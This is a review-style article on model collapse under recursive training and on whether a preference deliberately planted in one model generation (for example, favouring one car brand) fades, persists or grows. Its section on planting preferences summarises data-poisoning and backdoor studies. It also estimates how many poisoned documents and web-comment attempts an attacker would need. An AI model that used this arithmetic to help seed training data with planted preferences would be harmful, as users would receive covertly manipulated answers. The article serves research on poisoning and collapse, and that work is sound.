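# Model collapse and the fate of a minority preference planted in one model generation

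## Recursive training, planted preferences and two running examples

Model collapse is the degradation that occurs when successive generations of generative models learn from the output of earlier ones. In language models, its best-known symptom is the loss of rare content. Suppose someone deliberately shifts one model's answers so that it recommends a certain brand or takes a certain side a little more often than human writers do, and later models then learn from that model's text. Model collapse would tend to erase such a small shift, but the shift could also persist or grow.

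### How a model's text reaches its successors

A language model is a program that, given the preceding text, assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the tokens that came next in the training text. To generate text, the model draws a token at random according to its probabilities, appends it and repeats the process.

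Under this training rule, a model does best by copying frequencies. If a question comes up many times in the training text, with 2% of the replies on one side, a model that gives that side a probability *p* has an average error on the question of −0.02 ln *p* − 0.98 ln(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 0.02. An ideal learner therefore takes the minority side in 2% of its own answers. Real models depart from this ideal. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) observes that training corpora contradict themselves, yet models tend to prefer the correct answer. Its main test corpora contain each mathematical problem once with a right solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that copied frequencies would give the right solution a probability of exactly one half. Here too, frequency matching is best treated as a baseline for measuring departures.

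Model output gets into later training sets partly because people publish it and crawlers collect it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Developers also use models to produce training text on purpose, especially for the later stages of training that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) cites documented cases in which models produced more than 98% of the data for those stages. Training text written by a model is called synthetic data.

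Recursive training repeats the step to produce a chain of models, called a lineage, in which each model is a generation. Gilestro reduces one generation to three operations: draw *n* samples from the parent model, add *m* samples of real data if there are any, and fit the child to the *n* + *m* pooled samples. In the simplest version, the child adopts the frequencies observed in the pool. An answer that makes up 6 of 100 pooled samples has a 6% share in the child, whatever its share was in the parent.

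Researchers disagree on what counts as collapse in such a chain. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 publications and found eight definitions, some of which contradict each other. Several concern the model's average error on real text, which can stay low while particular kinds of content vanish. The definitions relevant to a planted preference concern the shape of the distribution. In early collapse, a lineage loses the rare items in the distribution, known as its tail. In late collapse, it converges on a narrow set of outputs that barely resembles the human original.

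The outcome of recursive training depends heavily on what each generation trains on besides the latest model's output. Under the *replace* regime, it trains on nothing else. Under *accumulate*, new synthetic data are added to all the earlier data, including the original human text, which remains available but makes up a shrinking share. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared these two regimes and argued that accumulation is the more realistic assumption. Kazdan, Schaeffer and Dey, in *Collapse or Thrive*, added a variant in which the data accumulate but each generation trains on a subset of fixed size. Another possibility is to collect fresh human data at every generation, which provides a new sample of what people write each time instead of reusing one finite sample. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consuming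 Generative Models Go MAD*, compared fixed and fresh real data in image generators.

### Planting a preference

A planted preference is a deliberate shift in how often a model gives a certain answer to a question. It needs no trigger phrase, so any user who asks the question may get that answer. Someone can plant a preference through training data by writing passages containing the question followed by the favoured answer, then putting them where a crawler will find them. A model that trains on the crawl learns a higher probability for that answer.

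Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted preferences in controlled experiments, using short passages that favour Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on web text mixed with small amounts of these passages. They then measured the planted company's win rate, which is how often a model assigned a higher probability to a completion favouring that company than to the same completion with the names swapped. In the largest model, passages amounting to 0.001% of the training tokens raised the win rate from 52.5% to 63.7%. Later training on clean assistant dialogues removed most of the effect, leaving a gain of 2.3 points over an unpoisoned model with the same later training.

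*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the usual reference for how many documents it takes to plant a behaviour. In its experiments, 250 documents were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. However, the behaviour was a backdoor, in which the model produced gibberish after a trigger string and wrote normally otherwise.

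The figure of 250 may not carry straight over to preferences, although Gilestro treats it as a case of a general rule that the uptake of a rare item depends on the number of copies that reach the model and not on the amount of other data. A trigger string is presumably very rare in ordinary text, so almost all the model's evidence about what follows it comes from the attacker. Planted comparisons of Citroen with Renault, however, compete with those by human writers. *Layer of Truth* (2025) gives some idea of this competition through experiments that continued the training of existing models on text containing false answers to factual questions. The models preferred the planted answer in 5–9% of cases at a poison ratio of 0.1 and in 27–33% at a ratio of 0.5.

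Document length matters too. The backdoor documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The smallest dose that Graf and colleagues gave their largest model was similar, at about 520,000 tokens (0.001% of some 52 billion). But their passages are only about 40 words long, so that dose takes roughly 10,000 insertions. They tested no smaller dose, so the minimum needed to plant a preference could be lower.

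The difference changes how many pages an attacker would have to comment on. Graf and colleagues estimate the chance that a planted web comment ends up in a training corpus by multiplying three proportions: 3.4% of crawled pages carry comments, 71.9% of the comments survive text extraction, and 5.5% of the pages then pass the filters. At the resulting rate of about 0.13%, getting 250 comments into the corpus would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, and getting 10,000 in would take between seven and eight million. An attacker might manage either with automated commenting, but only the count of 250 comes from the experiment with 250 documents, and those documents were far longer than comments.

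### A preference is a share of answers

The size of a preference is a conditional share: among the occasions on which a question arises, the proportion that receive a given answer. In symbols, the share of answer *a* to question *q* is

share(*a* | *q*) = (number of answers to *q* that give *a*) / (number of answers to *q*).

The minority side's share of the whole corpus differs from its conditional share and is usually tiny. In a corpus of a billion documents, 10,000 might discuss a certain question, with 200 of those on the minority side. That side would appear in 0.00002% of all documents, but its conditional share would be 2%, which is the share a user encounters when asking the question.

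The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many documents planting takes. Suppose *N* human documents discuss the question, a share *h* of them give a particular answer, and the planter wants the model to give that answer with share *s*. If the model copies frequencies, the planter needs to add *N*(*s* − *h*)/(1 − *s*) documents that give the answer. Raising the share from 2% to 6% takes 426 documents if 10,000 human documents discuss the question, and about 42,600 if a million do. The other 999 million documents in the corpus do not affect the calculation, which fits the finding that a backdoor takes the same number of documents in a large corpus as in a small one.

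The Citroen experiment compares two answers at a time, so a win rate of 63.7% does not mean that a model would recommend Citroen in 63.7% of its answers. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* illustrates the difference. If the correct answer has a probability of one half and the errors divide the other half among *N* forms, the correct answer beats each single error as soon as *N* is 2 or more, although its own probability is still one half.

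### What "minority" can mean

Whether a planted preference counts as rare content depends on which of three things the word "minority" refers to.

A topic may be rare, in that few documents discuss it and models learn little about it. *NanoKnow* (2026) sorted questions by the number of training documents that contained a verified answer, and found that small language models were more than twice as accurate on questions with more than fifty such documents as on questions with one to five. When a rare topic fades from a lineage, later models lose what earlier ones had learned about the subject.

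An answer can be rare even when its topic is common. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 language models to name a vegetable in one word, most of them eight times. Potato made up 4 of the 828 answers. Without those four, the answers would have included one fewer vegetable, but the topic of vegetables would have been just as common.

And an answer may lead its rivals without reaching half. In the same census honesty was the commonest virtue with 23% of the answers, and serendipity was the commonest reply to "Pick a word" with 46%. Most answers to the question about virtues were something other than honesty, yet no other virtue came up as often. Toyota, with 94% of the answers for car brands, is a minority in no sense. (These shares pool the whole panel of models. A single model may be more concentrated or less.)

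The census also gives a reason for caution about the frequency-matching baseline. According to Parikh, if answers were drawn in proportion to how common the words are in text, the leading answer would average 12%, but the observed average was 63%. Word frequency is only a rough guide to how people would answer, since they write "potato" for many reasons besides naming a vegetable. Lists of people's answers when asked to name members of a category are a closer comparison, and the models' answers were also more concentrated than these in 18 of 20 categories.

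### Examples A and B

Two invented examples illustrate the distinction. In Example A, a question has two sides, and 2% of human text takes the minority side. Someone plants a preference for that side, raising its share to 6%. In Example B, ten brands each get 10% of the recommendations in human text. Someone plants a preference for one brand, raising its share to 14%. The other nine share the remaining 86%, or about 9.6% each.

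| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Share in human text | 2% | 10% |
| Share after planting | 6% | 14% |
| Excess over human text | 4 points | 4 points |
| Planted share relative to human share | 3 times | 1.4 times |
| Strongest rival after planting | 94% | about 9.6% |
| Rank after planting | second of two | first of ten |

The excess, the planted share minus the share in human text, is four percentage points in both cases. Measured by proportional growth, A is a much larger intervention than B. But the planted view in A remains far behind its only rival, while the planted brand in B goes from a ten-way tie to first place, with one recommendation in seven. A program that always returned the most probable answer would never give the planted view in A and would always give the planted brand in B. Head-to-head comparisons would mislead in the same way, because they would show no change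 in A, where the view loses before and after planting, and a win over every other brand in B.

Ten equal brands are an idealisation, as Toyota's 94% shows. Four extra points would not overturn a lead that large. Example B represents questions where the answers are close enough for a small increase to determine which one leads.

### Erosion, maintenance, amplification and lock-in

After planting stops, the planted preference's share can fall back towards the human level (erosion), stay near the planted level (maintenance) or rise above the planted level (amplification). In Example B, a brand at 11% after several generations has eroded, one at 14% has been maintained and one at 20% has been amplified. Lock-in means maintenance or amplification over many generations with no further planting. In Example A, the share may also fall past the human level of 2% to zero, in which case the lineage has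 lost both the planted excess and the genuine human minority.

This report takes its vocabulary from Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, but uses "erosion" for what they call "decay". In their basic experiment, they fine-tune a model (give it a short round of additional training) on a small set of examples that express some trait, such as flattery or pessimism about a company's shares. They sample text from the result, fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on that text, and repeat. Since every cycle restarts from the same original, only the text can carry the trait forward. They count a run as amplification if the trait's score, on a scale of 1 to 100, climbs at least 15 points above its seeded level in the fourth cycle or later. The score measures how strongly responses express the trait, not the share of responses that express it, and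 a 15-point threshold suits large changes in style better than an excess of four points.

Measuring a small share takes many answers. If a model takes the planted side in Example A 6% of the time, there is a 61% chance (0.94⁸) that it never does so in eight answers. With 1,000 answers, the standard error is about 0.75 points, which is small enough to tell 6% from 2%.

Several forces can move the share between generations. Drift is random change that occurs because each generation learns from a finite sample of the last. If no other force acts, drift ends with the share at 0% (extinction) or 100% (fixation). Learners and sampling methods can distort the distribution by sharpening it, which moves probability towards the most common items, or by smoothing it, which spreads probability onto rare and unseen ones. Selection is any process that makes some outputs more likely than others to enter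 the next training set or to earn reward in training. None of these forces depends on whether an answer got its share from human writers or from a planter, except where someone selects for or against the planted answer. It remains an open question whether these forces remove four extra points as part of the tail or keep them.

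## What the model collapse experiments did and found

Two research groups published the founding experiments on model collapse in 2023, one working mainly with a small language model and the other with image generators. In both cases, the output became less varied over the generations.

### A language model trained on its own continuations

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues named model collapse in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), after first calling it "model dementia". They published a revised version in *Nature* as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model that Meta had already trained on a large body of text. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Training every generation from scratch would have cost much more, and they considered fine-tuning more realistic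 because most developers start from an existing model.

The researchers cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens. After fine-tuning a model, they gave it each block and had it write the next 64 tokens. These continuations formed an artificial dataset as large as the original, and they trained the next generation on it. They continued to a ninth generation and ran the whole chain five times with different random seeds.

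The researchers measured performance by perplexity on real articles. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. OPT-125m's perplexity fell from 115 to 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. In one version of the experiment, later generations trained for five epochs (passes through the data) without any of the original articles, and perplexity worsened by roughly 20 to 28 points. In the other, each generation's training set included a random 10% of the original data, training lasted ten epochs, and perplexity worsened only slightly. This is evidence for keeping human data, but it does not isolate the effect of that data, because the number of epochs changed too.

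Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model, which was fine-tuned on real articles, to score the text that later generations wrote. The first model assigned high probability to more and more of that text, but there was also a growing long tail of text that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about English parish churches, the first model continued with Perpendicular Revival architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The later models had lost rare human content and introduced rare content of their own. When the researchers penalised repetition, perplexity doubled and the later models did even worse, so repetitive phrasing was not the cause.

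The result is hard to apply to a rare answer because the experiment generated text with beam search instead of drawing tokens at random. Beam search keeps the five most promising continuations at each step and returns the most probable one at the end. Where answers differ by a single word, it returns the most probable answer every time, so the planted view in Example A would disappear after one generation however large the sample. The experiment therefore combined chance loss with a strong bias towards common text, and perplexity cannot separate the two.

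Both versions also used human text throughout. The prompts always came from the original articles, and the researchers used real validation text to choose which model later generations were based on. They note that collapse could therefore be more pronounced in practice.

The researchers also ran longer chains with simpler models. *Study reveals serious defects in models trained on their own content*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, reports that one chain consisted of 2,000 generations of Gaussian mixtures, which describe data as overlapping bell curves. Each mixture was fitted to 1,000 samples from the previous one. Another chain consisted of 20 generations of variational autoencoders, a kind of image generator, producing handwritten digits. As in the language experiment, later generations drifted towards samples that were probable under the original model. But they did not always converge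 completely on a single output, and the rate depended heavily on the problem.

### Three sources of error

The preprint attributed collapse to two sources of error. The *Nature* version split one of them in two, and later papers usually cite the resulting three.

Statistical approximation error comes from finite samples. A rare answer may not appear in the text that one generation writes, and a successor that copies frequencies will then never give it. Larger samples reduce the error but don't remove it. With ten million draws from a bell curve centred on zero, Shumailov and colleagues still estimated the centre at 0.00025. They consider this error the primary source because the process would otherwise stop after the first generation. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) showed in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion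 to its count in the original corpus.

Functional expressivity error arises when the model is too simple to represent the data. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of fitting one bell curve to data that form two. Suppose 94% of the data lie around 0 and 6% around 10, each group with a standard deviation of 1. The best single bell curve is centred at 0.6, with a standard deviation of about 2.6. It assigns only 0.06% of its probability to values above 9, where 5% of the data lie, and 29% to the gap between 2 and 8, which contains almost no data. The small group is lost even with unlimited data. A second generation fitted to this curve would reproduce it exactly, so on its own this error causes no further loss after the first fit.

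Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure. Even with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the learning algorithm or the objective may favour some patterns over others. If each round of training cut a rare answer's share by a tenth, a share of 6% would fall to 5.4% after one generation and to about 2.1% after ten. A bias in the other direction would make the share grow.

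For a planted preference, it matters most whether an error pushes the preference's share in a consistent direction. Finite sampling makes the share drift at random, which leaves it unchanged on average. The other two errors can push it the same way in every lineage. They can also offset the sampling error or add to it. For example, a more flexible model may capture a rare answer that a simpler one would miss, or it may fit the noise in a small sample.

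### Image generators in three kinds of loop

Alemohammad and colleagues called the degradation Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease. They trained each generation from scratch in three kinds of loop. The fully synthetic loop uses no real images after the first generation, the synthetic augmentation loop adds the same real images every time, and the fresh data loop adds newly drawn ones.

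In their main experiments, the researchers used StyleGAN2 to generate faces and a diffusion model to generate handwritten digits. They separately measured quality (how closely generated images resemble real ones) and diversity (how much of the variety in real images the generated ones cover). They also varied how they sampled. Many image generators have a setting that makes pictures cleaner but less varied, and people who publish generated images tend to use it or pick the best results by hand.

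With plain sampling in the fully synthetic loop, quality and diversity both fell. The faces developed a cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger with each generation, and the digits were illegible by the tenth. Favouring cleaner images preserved quality but made diversity fall faster. The digits stayed readable, but the examples of each numeral became more alike, approaching a single version. A rare item can therefore disappear over successive generations even if the output still looks good.

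The cross-hatching was absent from the real photographs and was amplified from one generation to the next. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that it may be a fingerprint of the network's architecture. If so, every generation would add to it. A preference planted once would not be reinforced in this way unless the learner or some form of selection favoured it, so the growth of the pattern is poor evidence that planted preferences grow.

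Adding a fixed set of real images slowed the decline in quality and diversity but did not stop it. With enough fresh real images in each generation, neither declined, and the lineage settled in a state that did not depend on the model it started from. If the same held for opinions in text, a preference planted in one generation would have no lasting effect. However, bias from the learner or the sampling method could still make the lineage settle at a level of the preference different from the human one.

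In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) found that repeated fine-tuning on model output reduced the diversity of words, sentence structures and meanings in the text. These measures differ from how often models express a given opinion. A lineage of models could come to phrase every car recommendation the same way while still recommending Citroen as often as before.

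### Fluent text with failing facts

Later work looked at particular kinds of content. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, an assistant model with about a billion parameters, for up to fifteen generations. They trained it on text from WikiText-2, with 25%, 50% or 100% replaced by the previous model's continuations. Each generation trained for only half an epoch, so that changes would appear gradually. They then tested the models on 500 questions about global facts, world religions, geography and history.

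Accuracy fell while the answers remained well formed and confident. The text degenerated into repetition and gibberish only later, and mainly in the fully synthetic lineage. Less synthetic text delayed the loss of accuracy, which came early in the run with 100% synthetic text, around the middle with 50% and late with 25%.

In one example, the researchers asked why the Spanish came to the Americas and supplied a passage about Hernán Cortés as context. The original model gave the correct answer, territorial expansion, with a probability of 0.999. In the lineage trained on 25% synthetic and 75% real text, the fourth generation still gave that answer. The sixth instead answered "escaping oppression at home" with a probability of 0.936, which rose to 0.982 by the tenth, although nobody had planted that answer. The researchers chose this question as an illustration, so it does not show how often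 such reversals happen.

A plausible reason is that the real text had little to do with the question. General Wikipedia articles may keep a model's prose coherent without giving it any evidence about Spanish motives. Consistent with this, when Keisha and colleagues restricted the training text to passages related to world religions, accuracy on that subject fell by about 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 points with general text. Human data may therefore protect the human share of an answer only if they include people answering that question.

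The prompt also affected how soon performance collapsed. With half of the text synthetic, performance on US history collapsed by about the sixth generation when the prompt included worked examples, and by about the eighth when the researchers asked for a short answer. A planted preference could likewise seem to fade sooner with one prompt than with another.

The study covers one small model, and its write-up is inconsistent in places. An appendix reverses the meaning of the variable for the synthetic share. It also gives mean accuracies of 41% to 72% for the three prompt formats, but the corresponding graph stops at 35%. The finding that factual accuracy fails before fluency has better support than the exact figures.

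### Forecasting the loss of a rare group

Running a long chain takes a lot of computation, particularly when chance affects the results and every setting needs hundreds of repetitions. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, tried to forecast the outcome from the behaviour of single generations. Each generation trains on 128 examples, some of them fresh real data and the rest from the previous model. They wanted to predict how likely the model is, after six rounds of retraining, to produce typical examples of a rare group at less than half their real rate.

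The researchers calculated the exact probability of each possible number of rare examples in the next training set. Separately, they trained many individual models on sets with known numbers of rare examples and measured how much rare content each model produced. They combined these results to forecast all six rounds, then compared the forecast with chains they actually ran.

On simple two-dimensional data, the forecasts of that probability were off by an average of 2.60 to 5.69 percentage points for nine of ten types of generative model. For the tenth, a standard version of the diffusion sampler DDIM, the average error was 16.38 points. The kind of output it produced changed from round to round, and by the sixth round 47.4% of the samples on the rare side were outliers. Forecasting from single generations works only if the learner responds to a given training set in much the same way throughout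 the chain.

The image experiment showed that counting a minority's members can hide a decline in its typical examples. The real data were 80% T-shirts and 20% bags, and Zhang and colleagues added noise to the generated images before reusing them. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than 20% of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share, compared with 82% without the noise. The noise had turned some T-shirts into images that the classifier labelled as bags, while typical bags became less typical. Similarly, the planted brand in Example B might still appear in 14% of answers after outright recommendations had turned into passing mentions, so a count of brand names would not show the decline.

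Zhang and colleagues did not test language models. In principle, their method would work well for studying a planted preference. One could train individual models on text with known shares of an answer, record how often each model gives that answer, and chain the results across generations.

### Eight meanings of collapse

In the experiments so far, researchers have recorded rising perplexity, falling diversity, invented content and wrong answers, and called them all collapse or something similar. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this inconsistent usage has led researchers to misunderstand one another. The table lists their eight definitions and shows whether each would detect a change in a planted preference.

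| What "collapse" refers to | Would it register a change in a planted preference? |
|---|---|
| A catastrophic rise in average error on real data | No, the change is far too small |
| Any rise in average error on real data | In principle, but planting causes the rise and erosion reverses it |
| Average error that grows without limit | No |
| Variety that shrinks towards zero | Yes, but the planted answer may be the survivor or the casualty |
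| A change in how much models gain from more data | No |
| Distinct groups that vanish or merge | Yes, if the planted answer is one of the groups |
| Loss of rare content | Yes in Example A; in Example B the planted brand is the commonest |
| Output with no counterpart in real data | Only if the planted answer is absent from human text |

Average error is a poor guide because a single question is a tiny part of a corpus. In Example A, the formula from the previous section gives an error of 0.098 on the question for a model at the human share of 2%, and 0.117 for a model at the planted share of 6%. If 10,000 of a billion documents each contain one answer to the question, the average error over all documents is only about two ten-millionths higher for the second model. When the preference later erodes, the average error falls again, so the lineage improves slightly by this measure.

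For a question with two answers, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the planted answer's share. It is about 0.056 when *p* is 6%, and zero when *p* is 0% or 100%. Complete collapse, in the sense of zero variance, could therefore mean that the planted answer has disappeared or taken over.

Schaeffer and colleagues use the founding papers to show how easily the definition of model collapse shifts. Shumailov and colleagues defined early collapse as the loss of rare content, then proved a theorem about repeatedly fitting a bell curve to its own samples. In that theorem, the curve's width shrinks to zero and its expected distance from the original grows without limit. The narrowing contributes only a bounded amount to that distance, and the rest comes from random drift in the curve's centre. A lineage of models can therefore move far from its human starting point for reasons unrelated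 to the loss of rare content.

They also dispute the reading of the OPT-125m result. Perplexity rose at first, then fell back and levelled off between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's. They argue that this counts as collapse only because the later models produced text that the original would not have produced, and not because error grew without limit, groups merged or the tail was lost. The experiment is thus weaker evidence that rare human content disappears than its reputation suggests, although the shift towards text to which the first model assigned high probability gives that conclusion some support.

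The image experiments led to a similar disagreement. When Alemohammad and colleagues added synthetic faces to a fixed set of real ones, a standard measure of distance from real images doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. They called this collapse because the models had become worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error stayed bounded. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) accepts that the error plateaus but points out that the models at the plateau are still worse than the first generation. A plateau in overall error doesn't show what happens to a planted preference, which could vanish or come to dominate the answers to its question without visibly changing that error.

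Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions, above all that developers discard all earlier data after each generation. They still regard the loss of rare content as a real threat. Some later authors state which meaning of "model collapse" they intend. For example, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) specify in a footnote in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that they mean shrinking variance.

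### The share of an opinion

None of these experiments planted a preference or tracked how often successive models took a particular side on a contested question. Of these, Keisha and colleagues came closest, by recording how often a model chose the same option across a whole set of questions. This would reveal a habit of format, such as always picking C, but not whether the model had come to favour one brand or one side of an argument. Studies of demographic and political bias come closer, and are discussed below with the distortions that produce such bias.

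Shumailov and colleagues discussed deliberate manipulation, comparing the spread of generated text to click farms and troll farms, and said that language models change the scale at which such poisoning can happen. But they treated data poisoning as a related subject that cannot fully explain collapse, and their experiments started from clean data. They also did not train models on text from other model lineages. In practice, models also learn from text written by other developers' models, and *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that little work has examined the long-term effects. A preference planted in one developer's model could reach another's in this way, or meet competing text from models that never had it.

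Measuring a planted share would require a simpler test than most of those above. Researchers would ask every generation the same question roughly a thousand times, and do the same with a second lineage that had no planted preference. Without the second lineage, they could not tell a surviving preference from a tendency the models would have developed anyway, as Gemma did with the question about the Spanish.

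## Loss by chance when each model learns from a finite sample

Drift alone will make two lineages that start from the same model diverge, even if nothing favours any answer. The effect of chance is easiest to see with every other force removed. In this neutral case, every model copies the frequencies in its training data exactly, trains only on the latest model's output (the replace regime), and draws each answer independently.

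### From one generation to the next

Suppose a model gives the planted answer with probability *p*, and its output contains *n* answers to the question. The number of planted answers among them, *K*, follows a binomial distribution, written Binomial(*n*, *p*):

P(*K* = *k*) = [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The next model's share is *K*/*n*. Since *K* averages *np*, the expected share stays at *p*. The variance of the next model's share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. In Example A, where the planted share is 6%, a sample of 10,000 answers contains 600 planted ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 24. The next model's share will usually lie between 5.8% and 6.2%. With only 100 answers, the usual range is 3.6% to 8.4%.

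A sample may also contain no planted answers, with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the lineage then loses the planted answer permanently. For Example A, this probability is 0.2% with 100 answers and 54% with ten. If all *n* answers are planted ones, the lineage permanently loses the rival instead. Any other count can still change in the next generation, so every lineage eventually reaches 0% or 100% planted answers.

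Before that happens, the average over many lineages stays at 6%, while the individual lineages spread out. The average of the squared share rises from *p*² to *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* in one generation, which means that *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/*n*. After *t* generations from a starting share *p*₀, the variance of the share across lineages is therefore

*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) × [1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ].

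Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, derive the equivalent result for any number of competing answers. They prove that when each generation trains only on its predecessor's output, one answer is certain to end up with all the probability, a state they call "total collapse".

### The Wright–Fisher process and the odds of taking over

Population geneticists have studied this process since the early twentieth century. The Wright–Fisher model describes a population of fixed size in which each generation replaces the last, and each new individual inherits its gene variant from a randomly chosen parent. Without mutation or natural selection, the number of individuals with a given variant follows the same binomial rule as *K*. As Gilestro points out, the population here is the set of training samples, not the models. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming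 Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (Yoon, Hu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same connection for the loss of words in language models. It adds that image generators work in a nearly continuous space, where no output is irrecoverably lost in this way.

The probability *f* that the planted answer reaches fixation equals its starting share. The final share is 1 with probability *f* and 0 otherwise, so its average is *f*, and the average stays at the starting share throughout. In Example A, the planted view therefore has a 94% chance of eventually being lost and a 6% chance of taking over. Suresh and colleagues derive the same rule from the transition probabilities of the binomial chain, and Seddik and colleagues prove it for any number of answers.

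Tracing the answers back gives the same result. Each answer after the first generation is in effect a copy of one from the generation before. After enough generations, all the answers descend from a single answer in the first sample. Every answer in that sample is equally likely to be the ancestor, and 6% of them take the planted side, so the ancestor has a 6% chance of taking that side.

Planting in Example A therefore triples the chance that the minority view takes over, from 2% to 6%, and lowers its chance of eventual loss from 98% to 94%. In Example B, the planted brand takes over with probability 14%, against about 9.6% for each rival. Being first of ten confers no advantage beyond the larger share. (If users or filters favour an answer, these odds change, as discussed in the section on selection.)

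Chance thus has no tendency to return a slanted lineage to the human level. Suppose a thousand lineages start at the planted share of 6% and another thousand at the human share of 2%. The gap between the two groups' average shares stays at four points in every generation. Eventually the view takes over in about 60 lineages of the first group and 20 of the second, and vanishes from the rest.

Because the average share stays constant, a share of 6% has roughly an even chance of reaching 12% before it reaches zero. A doubling of the planted preference in one lineage is therefore weak evidence of amplification by itself, unless *n* is large enough to make such a rise unlikely in the time available.

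### How long it takes

Seddik and colleagues give lower and upper bounds on the average number of generations until only one answer remains. For two answers in the proportions of Example A and *n* = 10,000, the bounds are about 2,260 and 11.3 million generations. The upper bound grows with the square of *n*, but their simulations suggest that the actual time grows roughly in proportion to *n*.

A standard approximation in population genetics, which treats the share as varying continuously, gives a more precise figure. The average time to either end state is

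*T* ≈ −2*n* [*p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)].

For *p* = 0.06, this is about 0.45*n*, or some 4,500 generations when *n* is 10,000. None of the papers on recursive training discussed here works through Example A, so this figure and those in the tables below are new calculations. The average combines lineages that lose the view, which take about 3,600 generations, with the few in which the view takes over, which take about 19,400.

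| Answers per generation (*n*) | Standard deviation after one generation | Standard deviation after ten generations | Average time to loss or takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 points | 7.3 points | 45 generations |
| 1,000 | 0.75 points | 2.4 points | 450 generations |
| 10,000 | 0.24 points | 0.75 points | 4,500 generations |

Shumailov and colleagues ran a chain of about ten generations with OPT-125m. Over ten generations, drift would barely change a four-point excess with 10,000 answers per generation. The standard deviation would reach four points only if *n* fell to about 350.

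### The number of copies

A small plant may disappear much sooner than these averages suggest. Suresh and colleagues calculated how long a lineage remembers an item that appears *c* times in the original data. They consider a slightly different model, in which the next count is a draw from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the current count. This closely resembles the binomial model when the item is rare. The probability that the item is still present after *k* rounds of copying is

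1 − exp(−*c* *g*ₖ), where *g*₁ = 1 and *g*ₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−*g*ₖ).

The recursion comes from following individual copies. Each copy leaves one copy in the next generation on average, but has a 37% chance of leaving none. The item disappears once none of the original copies has descendants left, so an item that starts with more copies is more likely to survive. Suresh and colleagues show that *g*ₖ always lies between 1/*k* and 3/*k*, which explains the roughly proportional forgetting time mentioned earlier.

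With three planted mentions, the chance of survival to generation ten is between about 26% and 59% according to the bounds. The recursion gives *g*₁₀ ≈ 0.172, so the chance is about 40%. The next table shows the results of the same formula for other counts, including the 600 planted answers in Example A when *n* is 10,000.

| Copies at the start | Present after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
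|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 95% | 40% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 30 | nearly 100% | 99% | 44% | 6% |
| 600 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 70% |

In the binomial model, the probability of survival is at least as high as in the table, so chance erases a planted preference quickly only when few relevant samples carry it. However, an item counts as surviving if a single copy remains, so a lineage that still contains the preference may have lost most of the excess.

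Suresh and colleagues tested their bounds on n-gram models, which predict the next word from the last few words using counts from the training text. They started from WikiText-2 and had each generation produce a million tokens. The number of distinct tokens that survived closely followed the prediction, even for models with longer contexts, to which the proof does not apply. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) compares the Wright–Fisher prediction with lineages of models trained on Darwin and Melville. It attributes the collapse of its main model, which predicts each word from the previous two, to the loss of rare variants through sampling. In OPT-125m, however, the first copy lost more than drift predicts and later copies lost less. A later section discusses this and other departures from exact copying.

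### Replacing part of the corpus

The analysis so far assumes that each generation discards all earlier text. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyses what happens if a new generation replaces only a fraction α of the corpus. Its appendix considers a corpus of *M* words, *k* of which belong to a minority. A random selection of the old words stays, and the remaining α*M* words are drawn afresh from the current frequencies.

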